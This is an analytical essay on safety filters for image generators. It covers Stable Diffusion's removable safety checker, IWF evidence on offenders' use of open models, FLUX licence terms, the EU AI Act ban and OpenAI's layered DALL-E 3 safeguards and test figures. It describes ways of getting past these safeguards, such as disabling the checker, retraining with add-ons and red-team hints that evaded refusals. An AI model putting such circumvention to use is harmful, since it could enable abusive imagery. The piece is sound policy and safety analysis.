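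Schramowski needed to measure how often the generator produced inappropriate pictures and decided against using the checker because of its high false-block rate. He gives no figure for that rate, and he adds that the checker is suitable for warning users and withholding doubtful pictures. Both judgements are reasonable, because a wrong block makes one user retry, while the same error in a measuring tool would distort every result that depended on it.

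### Who gains from hiding the list

When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the Stable Diffusion team and the Hugging Face researchers who had integrated the model agreed that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit terms. The text that natolambert added to the model's Hugging Face page in *Add safety module functionality to readme* gives a different reason: the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

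Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users was a valid aim but thought the harm of hiding the list outweighed it. Application developers who don't know what a filter covers cannot judge whether it is good enough or what to add. Outsiders cannot improve a list they cannot read, and a hidden list could be used for censorship without anyone noticing. The researchers also cited the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works.

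Below natolambert's text, a reader asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detected besides nudity. It detected nothing else, and saying so would not have exposed anyone to an explicit word. To spare users the explicit wording, the developers could have published the categories on the model's page and kept the exact phrases behind a warning.

Keeping the concepts secret was even less effective against reverse-engineering, because they were short English phrases, the encoder was public, and each guess took almost no effort to test. People evading the checker did not need the list, since dilution works without knowing the concepts. Anyone with a downloaded copy could also switch the checker off.

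Rando and colleagues made the same criticism of closed services, including OpenAI's DALL-E, but it is less convincing there. A provider can suspend people who probe its list, so secrecy slows them down. The case for publishing the broad categories still holds, because users and customers of a hosted service also need to know what its filter covers.

The researchers also advised developers of future releases to keep a public record of each filter's known failures and to name a contact for people who find new ones. They favoured longer staged releases too. Access to Stable Diffusion went from selected researchers to everyone in 12 days, and the checker existed for only the last three, so outsiders had almost no time to test it.

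Their most ambitious claim was that cleaning the training data is probably much more effective than any filter on the output. Schramowski's measurements only partly support it. On prompts for sexual content, version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 35% of the time. Version 2.0, which Stability AI trained after rigorous filtering of sexual material, still did so 29% of the time. The filtering helped far more with unwanted nudity in response to prompts that named a nationality or ethnic group, where the share fell from 36% to 12%. Two automatic classifiers judged the pictures, and they make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

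## What followed once the checker could be switched off

Stable Diffusion's safety checker inspects an image only after the generator has finished it, so software that skips the check still has a complete picture to save. A person running the model at home could therefore remove the filter without changing the weights or knowing anything about embeddings and thresholds.

The checker is a separate component, and *Safe Stable Diffusion*, Hugging Face's documentation for a variant of the model, lists a setting for whether the software should expect one. The developers also defined what the program returns when no check has run, so they had planned for people running it without a checker.

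### One line of code

In the autumn of 2022, students of fast.ai, a free online course in machine learning, shared ways to turn the checker off. Some edited their installed copy of Hugging Face's Diffusers library by hand, according to the forum thread *Lesson 10 official topic*. Version 0.5.1 made this unnecessary. The day after its release, a post in *Lesson 9 official topic* explained that users could load the model without the checker by writing one line of code.

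One student in the Lesson 10 thread turned the checker off and still got black pictures, so the cause was probably a fault elsewhere in the software. Some complaints that the checker wrongly blocked images may have had similar causes.

The Lesson 9 post asked readers to use the option only for experiments and research, not in anything public-facing, and warned that they might otherwise breach the model's licence. Hugging Face's library similarly prints a warning when someone loads Stable Diffusion without the checker. The warning strongly recommends keeping the filter on in public services and switching it off only to study the model's behaviour or audit its results. The software then runs normally.

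### The dispute over a removable filter

Researchers need to see what a generator draws before a filter hides it. Schramowski could not have measured how often Stable Diffusion produced unrequested nudity if the software had blacked out the pictures. Programmers also have a reason to switch the checker off. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, part of a programming textbook, suggests doing so temporarily during testing, because the checker blacks out harmless pictures by mistake.

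The same passage wrongly says that the checker looks for violent content, when all 17 of its forbidden concepts concern sex or nudity. A programmer who believed the book and turned the checker back on before launch would have had no protection against violent pictures. In that case, the secrecy of the list, which Rando and colleagues criticised, would have done more harm than the option to turn the checker off.

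Supporters of a removable filter also argue that whoever builds a product on the model should choose its limits. A life-drawing course and a children's app need different filters, and Stability AI could not have suited both with one setting. This is a good argument for companies, which can lose customers or be sued. It does little to justify letting people remove the filter when they generate pictures alone at home, where they have no customers and nobody else sees the results.

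The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse imagery, is one of the main critics. In the foreword to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its chief executive, Kerry Smith, argues that developers must build child safety into a model from the outset. A checker that users can delete doesn't meet that demand, however well it works. Smith also wants independent bodies to test models before release.

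The research argument supports giving researchers an unfiltered copy. It is a weaker reason to give everyone one, although a restricted copy could still leak. Stability AI restricted access at first, but only briefly.

### Who runs a generator without a filter

There is no reliable count of people who have deleted the checker, because a generator running on a home computer doesn't send usage records to anyone. Some users never had to delete it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 asked how to turn the checker on. One followed the advice but still got no result from the checker, then traced the problem to an old version of Diffusers. A programmer could therefore accidentally launch a service with no filter.

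The software's output does not always make it obvious whether the checker ran. In the *Safe Stable Diffusion* variant, an empty entry where the flagged pictures should be can mean either that the checker found nothing or that no check took place.

The evidence about serious misuse comes mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts monitor offenders' forums. They describe open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice" because these models run locally, accept any prompt and lack meaningful moderation. The analysts also saw offenders advising each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Some forums ban anyone who tries to make abuse imagery with these services, because offenders there worry that a provider could keep records and trace them.

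These offenders fear being traced, so for them the main drawback of a hosted service is that someone else can see what they do. A more accurate checker in a downloaded copy would not create that risk, even if they left it on, so it could do less to deter them.

In 2025 IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse material. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. On its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year. The timing is consistent with a link between open models and the increase, but the totals include material made with any software, so they don't show how much came from people who deleted a filter and how much from people whose generator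 never had one.

IWF has more direct evidence about retraining. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, some made to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. Many custom models are LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a generator draws without altering its original weights. According to IWF, making one takes a few dozen pictures and an ordinary home computer. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) quotes an offender who was surprised at how "uncensored" a model was and expected fine-tuned versions to go further. The offender was impressed by what the weights could draw, which a checker does not change.

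Children's reports show that the harm is growing, but they are even weaker evidence of its cause. Report Remove, a British helpline run by IWF and the counselling service Childline, received 420 reports from children about suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026. It had received 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of the pictures may have come from local generators and others from "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs and require no technical skill.

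This evidence clearly shows that offenders prefer generators outside a provider's control, but it is much weaker on whether removing the checker caused the harm. Removing a filter only lets through images the model could already generate, so developers who wanted a limit to remain after download had to change the model itself.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and its training data

Stability AI ran a classifier over the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and left out those the classifier rated as likely to be sexual. Users could still delete the checker, but that would not bring back material the model had never learned.

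Many users complained that the new version drew human bodies badly. The filter had been so strict that it also threw out many ordinary pictures of people. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further on pictures selected with a much looser filter.

Schramowski's tests showed that the strict filter had not worked especially well against deliberate requests either. Users who disliked the change could keep the older versions, since Stability AI had no way to recall them. Packt's instructions for turning off the checker, for example, use version 1.5.

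Removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough. As IWF explains, a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual activity looks like can combine the two, even if its training data contained no example of both. A developer that relies on data filtering therefore has to remove a lot of legal adult material too, which makes the kind of damage users complained about in version 2.0 more likely.

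### Filters as a condition of the licence

Black Forest Labs, founded by several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, makes the FLUX generators. It sells access to some as a hosted service and lets people download the weights of others, and it treats the two groups very differently.

Black Forest Labs hosted an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, with filters against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery that customers could not adjust or remove, according to NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, a copy of the model's description. Customers could adjust other filters, such as the one for gore. People who download a FLUX model run any filters themselves, so the company relies on the licence to make them use filters.

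Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, users have two options:

- They can run content filters against unlawful and infringing content. These may be the ones that the company supplies.
- They can make sure that pictures undergo review for such content before anyone shows or distributes them.

A hobbyist who chooses review and never shares a picture has little to do under this clause. The licence separately forbids generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Another clause forbids removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model. The licence lets users choose their own filters, so the two clauses together probably allow someone to replace the supplied filters but not to run the model without safeguards.

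A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model. Users must also cover the company's losses from claims that arise from their failure to filter. These terms threaten a business, but an offender who already risks prison has little reason to worry about a licence.

The company's terms for businesses go further. Black Forest Labs revised the European Union version, *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), on 26 August. It contains the same choice between filters and review, but also lets the company require customers to use reasonable filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must report figures such as the number of pictures they generate, and must delete a model if the company tells them to. Black Forest Labs can therefore keep some track of paying customers, which it cannot do with anonymous hobbyists.

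Enforcement against everyone else depends on finding them. Black Forest Labs says on the model's page, *FLUX.2-dev*, that it may contact known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. Hugging Face counted 320,657 downloads of the model in one month, but the number of users is unknown because one person or program can download it many times. People must share their contact details before downloading from this page, but the licence lets them pass copies to others.

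A user can easily miss the requirement. The model's files include filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content, but the page's example program, meant for an ordinary gaming graphics card, makes a picture of a hermit crab and saves it without a separate filtering step. Someone who copies the example and changes the prompt would have to add the filters. Black Forest Labs could fix this by including them in the example.

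### Limits inside the model

Besides relying on the licence, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual material from the training data before releasing FLUX.2 and worked with the IWF to filter out known abuse images. It then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress certain concepts. Outside testers tried to get abusive pictures from the model using text, one uploaded picture or several uploaded pictures, and the company used the results for further fine-tuning.

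A final outside test used about 2,800 prompts to compare FLUX.2 with other open-weight generators. Black Forest Labs reports that its model showed "high resilience" and did better than the leading competitors. The company does not give the failure rates or name the testers, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was. Even so, this is a much more serious effort than adding a checker three days before a release.

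The tests measured whether a prompt or an uploaded picture could get forbidden content out of the finished model. They did not cover a user who trains the model further. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the weights, and more training can adjust them again. A LoRA can change the output without altering the original weights. Hugging Face's page lists 65 add-ons and 26 fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2. Most are presumably harmless, but they show that retraining an open model is normal.

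It is unclear whether an add-on could fully undo the company's work on FLUX.2. Data filtering should be harder to reverse than suppression, because someone has to supply the missing material instead of restoring something the model has already learned. The IWF found 202 custom models, so some offenders have the material and the patience, but this doesn't show how hard FLUX.2 would be to alter.

Other methods restrict the generation process without changing the model's weights. Schramowski's method, which Hugging Face distributes as *Safe Stable Diffusion*, steers each step of noise removal away from a described set of forbidden concepts. Unlike the safety checker, it acts before the image is finished. But the user's own software does the steering, and Hugging Face's documentation allows for users disabling it.

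Changing a generator's weights can also make it worse at unrelated subjects, so a developer has to accept some damage to ordinary use in return for a limit that takes more than one line of code to remove.

### The EU ban from December 2026

The European Union has made some of these safeguards a legal requirement. An amendment to its AI Act, published on 24 July 2026, adds two prohibitions that apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that generate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Companies have until that December date to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

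The amended article appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the act. A provider may not put a system on the market if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A general-purpose generator is also banned if all of the following are true:

- Producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system.
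- Getting that outcome does not require "significant technical modification".
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second condition matters most to a provider whose safeguards can be removed. Neither the article nor the explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines "significant technical modification". Leaving out a component by using an option that the software's own developers provide would be hard to describe as significant. A provider whose only safeguard was a checker like Stable Diffusion's would therefore be in a weak position, since people could foresee both the removal and the result.

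Retraining is a less clear case. A provider could argue that someone who trains an add-on has modified the system significantly. A regulator could reply that, according to the IWF, training one takes little time and no unusual equipment. The outcome might depend on how much new material the user has to supply.

The explanatory text lists measures that could count as safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Black Forest Labs uses most of them. A licence clause is a usage restriction but would probably not be enough by itself. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material from being produced or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. They must also address foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. A test like the one with 2,800 prompts would help a provider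 show that its measures meet this standard, especially if the provider published the failure rates.

Providers must also correct misuse, which is difficult once people have downloaded a model. The text allows for this by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, and it gives open-source releases as an example. An open-weight provider could improve the next version, ask websites to take down harmful variants and, if its terms allow it, order customers to delete the old model, but it could not repair every copy already in use.

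The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not permit prohibited practices, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act's earlier prohibitions (Paul, Weiss, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*). A developer that published only weights might still argue that the ban does not cover its model, because the ban applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model without something like a user interface as a component of a system. That defence would be difficult for Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which both published working software with their weights.

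The ban covers much less than most nudity filters do. It leaves out pictures of imaginary adults, cartoonish depictions and edits that do not make an existing intimate picture more explicit, such as a change of contrast. Stable Diffusion's checker would be a poor fit for these rules because it is meant to block all nudity and cannot determine whether a picture shows a real person or whether that person has consented. The law also allows legitimate testing of whether a system produces child sexual abuse material, where national law gives testers a defence.

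EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, describes the prohibitions in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) as "purported to address real harms" and objects that lawmakers rushed them, bypassing the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of bans. This complaint has some force because the phrase about technical modification is undefined. 5Rights, a children's-rights organisation that campaigned for the ban, welcomed it but still sees gaps.

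The AI Act's rules for people who use AI systems do not apply to personal, non-professional activity, such as deleting the checker at home, so national criminal law has to deal with private offenders. A British bill to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material was close to becoming law when IWF published its 2026 report. According to IWF, the United States has no federal law that explicitly criminalises such generators, although prosecutors can charge people for producing the pictures.

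## OpenAI's own tests of prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3

A provider that runs its image generator on its own servers can add checks that users cannot remove. When OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in October 2023, it also placed a language model, GPT-4, between the user and the generator. GPT-4 turned the user's description into a prompt, and DALL-E 3 generated the image from that prompt.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, includes test results for several of these checks. OpenAI has since retired the model, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests.

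### Five layers around a looser generator

OpenAI filtered DALL-E 3's training data less strictly than DALL-E 2's. It loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrow ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, the problem Howe criticised in DALL-E 2. Loosening them gave OpenAI a larger and less skewed training set. It probably also left the generator better able to draw what the policy forbids, and an early version could still produce nudity. OpenAI therefore had to rely more on the software around the generator to prevent such pictures.

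The card lists five layers in that software:

1. ChatGPT refuses some requests outright.
2. Prompt filters, including OpenAI's moderation service, check the messages between the user and ChatGPT. A violation leads to a refusal.
3. Blocklists cover several kinds of forbidden words and names. OpenAI compiled them from its experience with DALL-E 2, its own research and the behaviour of early users.
4. ChatGPT rewrites the request. It removes the names of public figures, gives people specific attributes and describes branded objects in generic terms.
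5. Image filters check the finished picture and can block it.

ChatGPT was supposed to remove a politician's name from a prompt and continue with the request, but to refuse a request for a picture in the style of a living artist. OpenAI also kept a blocklist of living artists' names.

Of the five layers, only rewriting can enforce a rule and still give the user a picture. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called it "essentially a stealth moderation system", because ChatGPT could quietly fix a request whose violation seemed unintentional. This is better than a refusal for someone with an innocent request, but users who don't notice the change may blame the generator for ignoring them.

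The word "stealth" fits Microsoft's version less well. Developers who used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service received the rewritten text with each picture, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a description of more than 80 words, with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Developers could not switch rewriting off or adjust it.

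Microsoft's rewriting enriched pictures and also included safety guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted characters and sexual, hateful or violent material. Azure's content filter ran after the rewriting step. If the filter read the rewritten text, it would have refused fewer innocent requests, but it could also have missed harmful intent that the rewriting had obscured. Microsoft's description does not make clear whether the filter also read the original request.

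### A named leader becomes "a political leader"

One request in the system card was for an image of Kim Jong-un, the leader of North Korea, on a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt, with a ukulele. ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader" and kept the beach, shirt and ukulele. In two other examples, it changed LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela to a well-respected elderly black politician.

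As the caption explains, OpenAI included these examples to show that the early version sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had explicitly requested. The Mandela case suggests how that could happen. The new description kept his age, race, profession and reputation, and a generator trained on captioned photographs could easily draw the most famous person who fits. The early version sometimes drew a real person even when the prompt asked only for a famous pop star, so deleting a name did not reliably keep the person out of the picture.

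In a trial with a small group of early users, who made more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found that about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. In response, it added ChatGPT refusals, a longer blocklist of names and a filter that detects public figures in the finished image. The filter matters most for the Mandela problem because it does not depend on how the prompt describes the person.

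### The public-figure tests

OpenAI then tested the whole system twice. For the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for pictures of public figures, and DALL-E 3 ran them with its safeguards on. A classifier looked for faces in the results, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified them, and people reviewed the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's.

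None in 500 is a good result, but a true rate of up to about 0.6% could plausibly have produced it, even if every prompt had yielded a picture. The launch version refused some kinds of request, so there were probably fewer than 500 pictures, which would make the evidence weaker. OpenAI does not say how many prompts the system refused in this test.

The second test used 500 prompts that users had written in the early trial and that OpenAI already knew were likely to produce images of public figures. Most were less direct than GPT-4's prompts.

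| Outcome | Share of the 500 prompts |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused, for example through the image filter | 29.0% |
| A picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
| A picture with a public figure | 0.7% |

OpenAI published three of these percentages, and the 36.5% is the remainder after subtracting them from 100%. ChatGPT let through about 66% of the prompts, and the image component then refused about 44% of those. If OpenAI had relied on ChatGPT's refusals alone, many more pictures of public figures would probably have reached users.

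The 0.7% also looks a little worse as a share of the pictures users received. Only 37.2% of the prompts led to a picture, so about 1.9% of the pictures, or one in 53, contained a public figure. The other 62.8% of the prompts were refused. Some of those may have been harmless, such as prompts that merely resembled a request for someone famous, but OpenAI did not count them, so the test has no false-block rate.

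The figures also don't isolate the effect of rewriting. The 36.5% includes both its successes and prompts that would not have produced a public figure that time anyway. Comparing the early and launch versions doesn't isolate the effect either, because OpenAI changed several layers between them. One passage of the card lists the additions as refusals, the blocklist and the image filter, while another also includes rewriting. The examples with Kim and Mandela suggest that some rewriting was already running in the early version. If so, most of the improvement from 2.5% to none came from the other layers.

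To measure the effect of rewriting, OpenAI would have had to run the same prompts with and without it and change nothing else. It could have done this easily because it controlled the whole system. Outsiders such as Villa and colleagues later had to estimate the effect from the images and refusals they received.

OpenAI also hired outside experts to attack the system, a practice called red teaming, and they found weaknesses that the percentages do not cover. They could get pictures of known people by hinting at who the person was. They could also get around refusals of misleading photorealistic scenes with particular changes of style. OpenAI gives no success rates for these findings because it treats red teaming as a way to explore what can go wrong.

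### An image filter for small details

The system card is much more precise about the image filter for sexual content, which OpenAI calls "racy" content.

Like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the filter starts with a CLIP image encoder, but it replaces the fixed phrases with a small classifier that OpenAI trained on labelled pictures. OpenAI kept the encoder frozen, so training changed only the classifier.

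The main difficulty was getting correct labels. OpenAI first ran its text moderation service on the prompts and gave each picture the label of its prompt. But forbidden prompts often produced harmless pictures, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI then scored the pictures with an image classifier from Microsoft. The classifier's yes-or-no outputs were unreliable, so OpenAI ranked the pictures by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand and set its own threshold for relabelling the rest.

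The filter also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive, a weakness Rando and colleagues had found in Stable Diffusion's checker. To make training pictures for this case, OpenAI started with 100,000 harmless and 100,000 racy pictures and kept those with the most reliable labels. It then replaced a random region covering 20% of each harmless picture with a racy picture. A classifier trained only on these could have learned to detect pasted patches, so OpenAI also made copies with another harmless picture in the same region. The two groups then differed only in the content of the patch.

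The last improvement concerned how the filter looked at wide and tall pictures. The original version cropped out the centre and ignored the rest, so it could not detect anything near the ends. The new one takes three overlapping or adjacent crops, such as left, centre and right, and keeps the highest score. If f is the classifier's score for a crop, the filter blocks a wide picture when

max( f(left), f(centre), f(right) ) > threshold.

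OpenAI tested each change on three sets of pictures. The hardest set contained 64 racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area. The table shows how many of these 64 each version caught, its catch rate on pictures from the early trial, and its false-block rate on a general test set.

| Version of the filter | Caught of 64 hard pictures | Catch rate, early trial | False-block rate, general set |
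| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 1 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More data with corrected labels | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Pasted patches | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three crops | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

The counts are calculated from OpenAI's percentages. Correcting the labels produced the largest single gain on the hard set, 17 pictures. The patches added ten and the crops nine. When OpenAI added the three crops to the first version of the filter, the count rose only from one to two, so the crops helped little until the classifier could recognise what was in them.

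Because the encoder was frozen, the patches can only have improved how the small classifier used CLIP's output. That output therefore already contained information about small details that the earlier classifier had ignored. This is encouraging for anyone building a filter on CLIP, although OpenAI does not specify whether its classifier used the single pooled embedding or the more detailed output for each patch of the picture.

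The rise from 1.6% to 78.1% is based on only 64 pictures, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose them. If it collected pictures that the first version had missed, that version was bound to do badly. The rise in the catch rate on the early-trial pictures, from 73.5% to 93.9%, is probably a better guide to how the filter ordinarily performs.

The false-block rate fell by more than half over the same changes, so the filter's higher catch rate did not come simply from blocking more pictures. It still blocked about one in ten harmless pictures in the general set. Using three crops did not change this rate, although taking the highest of three scores can only add blocks. The pictures in the general set may have been square, which would make the three crops identical. If so, the test could not have detected additional mistakes on wide pictures.

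### Steering a second attempt

The early version drew suggestive pictures for some innocent prompts. For example, a request for a person enjoying a picnic in a park produced what The Decoder described as a muscular, almost naked man. Blocking such a picture denies the user an image because of a fault in the generator, as Stable Diffusion's black squares sometimes did.

OpenAI therefore gave the generator a second try. When the image filter detects a racy picture, the system sends the same prompt back to DALL-E 3 with a special flag, and the filter's classifier steers the new attempt. The method builds on a published technique called classifier guidance. At each step of noise removal, the software also calculates which small changes to the unfinished picture would raise the classifier's score most quickly. To avoid racy pictures, it moves the picture the opposite way:

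next picture = usual next picture − s × (direction in which the racy score rises fastest)

The number s sets how strongly the classifier influences the second picture. If s is too small, that picture may be as racy as the first, and if it is too large, the picture may match the request less closely or lose quality. The formula shows only the general method, as OpenAI does not publish the details of its own version.

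Schramowski's method for Stable Diffusion also steers each step away from forbidden concepts, but it does so on every picture. OpenAI's method runs only after the filter has found a problem, so most pictures are unaffected. But it depends on the filter, so a racy picture that the filter misses is never regenerated.

The launch version still produced a racy picture for 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended ones. The public-figure test gave the same figure by coincidence. OpenAI gives no rate for the early version on these prompts, so the steering's share of the improvement cannot be calculated. OpenAI also used classifiers for the counting in its evaluations. If the one that counted racy pictures missed the same kinds as the filter, the true rate was higher than 0.7%.

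OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the thresholds so that safety measures did not reduce image quality too much. The approach is sensible for unintended pictures, where the user and the provider want the same thing. It offers less protection against someone who wants a forbidden picture, since that person can keep trying until the filter misses one.

### What rewriting cost

OpenAI also used prompt rewriting to make the people in images more diverse. By default, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe people more diversely when a request did not specify their appearance. The card uses the term "grounding" for adding details that the user left open.

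OpenAI admits that automatic rewriting can change the meaning of a request, add its own biases and go against what the user prefers. Early versions followed an instruction to describe people more diversely even when a picture had no people in it. In one example, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a land of potatoes.

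Adding even one word when rewriting a prompt can also have unpredictable side effects. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The word changed both the man's appearance and the blurred scenery behind him. In a prompt for a concert with two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian as well, but describing him as African had no such effect.

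OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts for diversity. It tested ChatGPT with its original instructions and with tuned ones, in each case alone, with GPT-4 as a second rewriter, and with GPT-3.5, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained for the task. The scores combine several subtasks and, in OpenAI's words, are "only meaningful in relation to each other".

| Second rewriter | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
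| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions and no second rewriter, the version that scored 64.0. It said it chose this version for speed, simplicity and user experience. The best variant scored 16.3 points higher than the worst, and tuning the instructions gained 3.2 of those points, so OpenAI gave up about four-fifths of the improvement it had measured.

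The decision is understandable because a second language model would have delayed every picture, including the great majority with nothing wrong in them. But the smaller trained model did slightly better than GPT-4 when it worked with the tuned instructions. Smaller models usually run faster, so the delay might have been tolerable. OpenAI does not publish the delays it measured.

These scores measure only diversity. The card has no similar table for how often rewriting removed a public figure's name or made a branded object generic. OpenAI concedes that it cannot anticipate every case involving brands, and that some common objects are so strongly associated with a trademark that the generator may draw it anyway. The studios suing Midjourney want it to refuse requests for their characters. OpenAI's experience suggests that rewriting prompts would help but would not be enough without also checking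 the images.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT one set of instructions covering richer descriptions, diversity, public figures and brands. Any change made for one purpose could affect the others, and readers cannot tell whether it did without separate scores for each.

### After DALL-E 3

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and removed the model from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, on 12 May 2026. Notebookcheck reports that the last version inside ChatGPT ended on 30 August 2026.

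DALL-E 3's successors are available for less time. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down gpt-image-2, a model dated 21 April 2026, in February 2027. Outside researchers therefore have less than ten months to test such a model through the API, but anyone can still test the safety checker in old copies of Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator, the first of the new generation, in March 2025. OpenAI (2025) describes it as an autoregressive model, which produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. DALL-E 3 was a separate model that needed a written prompt from ChatGPT, but the GPT-4o generator was part of the language model itself, which removed one reason for rewriting. The steered second attempt also could not carry over unchanged, because it worked on the noise-removal steps of a diffusion model.

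OpenAI continued to check both requests and outputs. It says classifiers for text and images have been part of the system since the GPT-4o launch. Its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists classifiers for the text of a request, classifiers for uploaded pictures and a final check on the output. The September card for Images 2.5 adds a combined check of uploaded pictures and prompts, meant to catch malicious edits.

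| DALL-E 3, October 2023 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT refuses some requests | A language model checks each request and refuses violations |
| Prompt filters | A safety reasoning model checks all text and uploaded pictures |
| Blocklists | Not listed |
| Rewriting | Not listed |
| Image filters for sexual content and public figures | The safety reasoning model checks the finished picture against OpenAI's policies |

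OpenAI no longer lists prompt rewriting among its safeguards, so it probably does not rely on rewriting to enforce policy. A language model may still expand or soften a request before the generator draws it, and OpenAI may regard that as ordinary operation rather than a safeguard. Microsoft tells Azure customers that rewriting applies only to models that return the revised prompt, so customers can check each model's output for one.

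OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 leaves the same uncertainty because it combines all the harmless pictures, which came from 77.0% of prompts, into one column. In some cases the generator may have refused to draw the forbidden part, in others it may have misinterpreted the prompt, and in others a language model may have toned down the request.

The larger 2.5 model produced more harmless pictures than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%) and triggered fewer blocks (21.9% against 23.1%). The share of forbidden pictures that users would have seen fell from 1.64% to 1.09%. OpenAI checked the differences with a McNemar test, which compares both systems on the same prompts and counts only those where the outcomes differ. The first two changes were statistically significant, but the drop in forbidden pictures was not.

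Results for individual subjects are less certain still:

| Subject of the prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture | Forbidden picture, Images 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

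For sexual prompts, the share of forbidden pictures fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which would fit a drop from four pictures to one in a set of 193 prompts. For extremism, it fell from 2.56% to zero, which would fit a drop of one picture in a set of 39. Wrongdoing was the only subject on which the larger 2.5 model did worse than Images 2.0. The smaller 2.5 model let through more forbidden pictures than the larger one, at 1.41% overall.

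The political result of 0.35% is not directly comparable with the 0.7% in DALL-E 3's public-figure test, because the two tests measured different things. In 2023 any picture of a public figure counted as a failure. The 2026 test has no category for public figures, though its category for other subjects includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". A flattering picture of a politician that would have failed in 2023 may therefore have passed in 2026. OpenAI also cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors.

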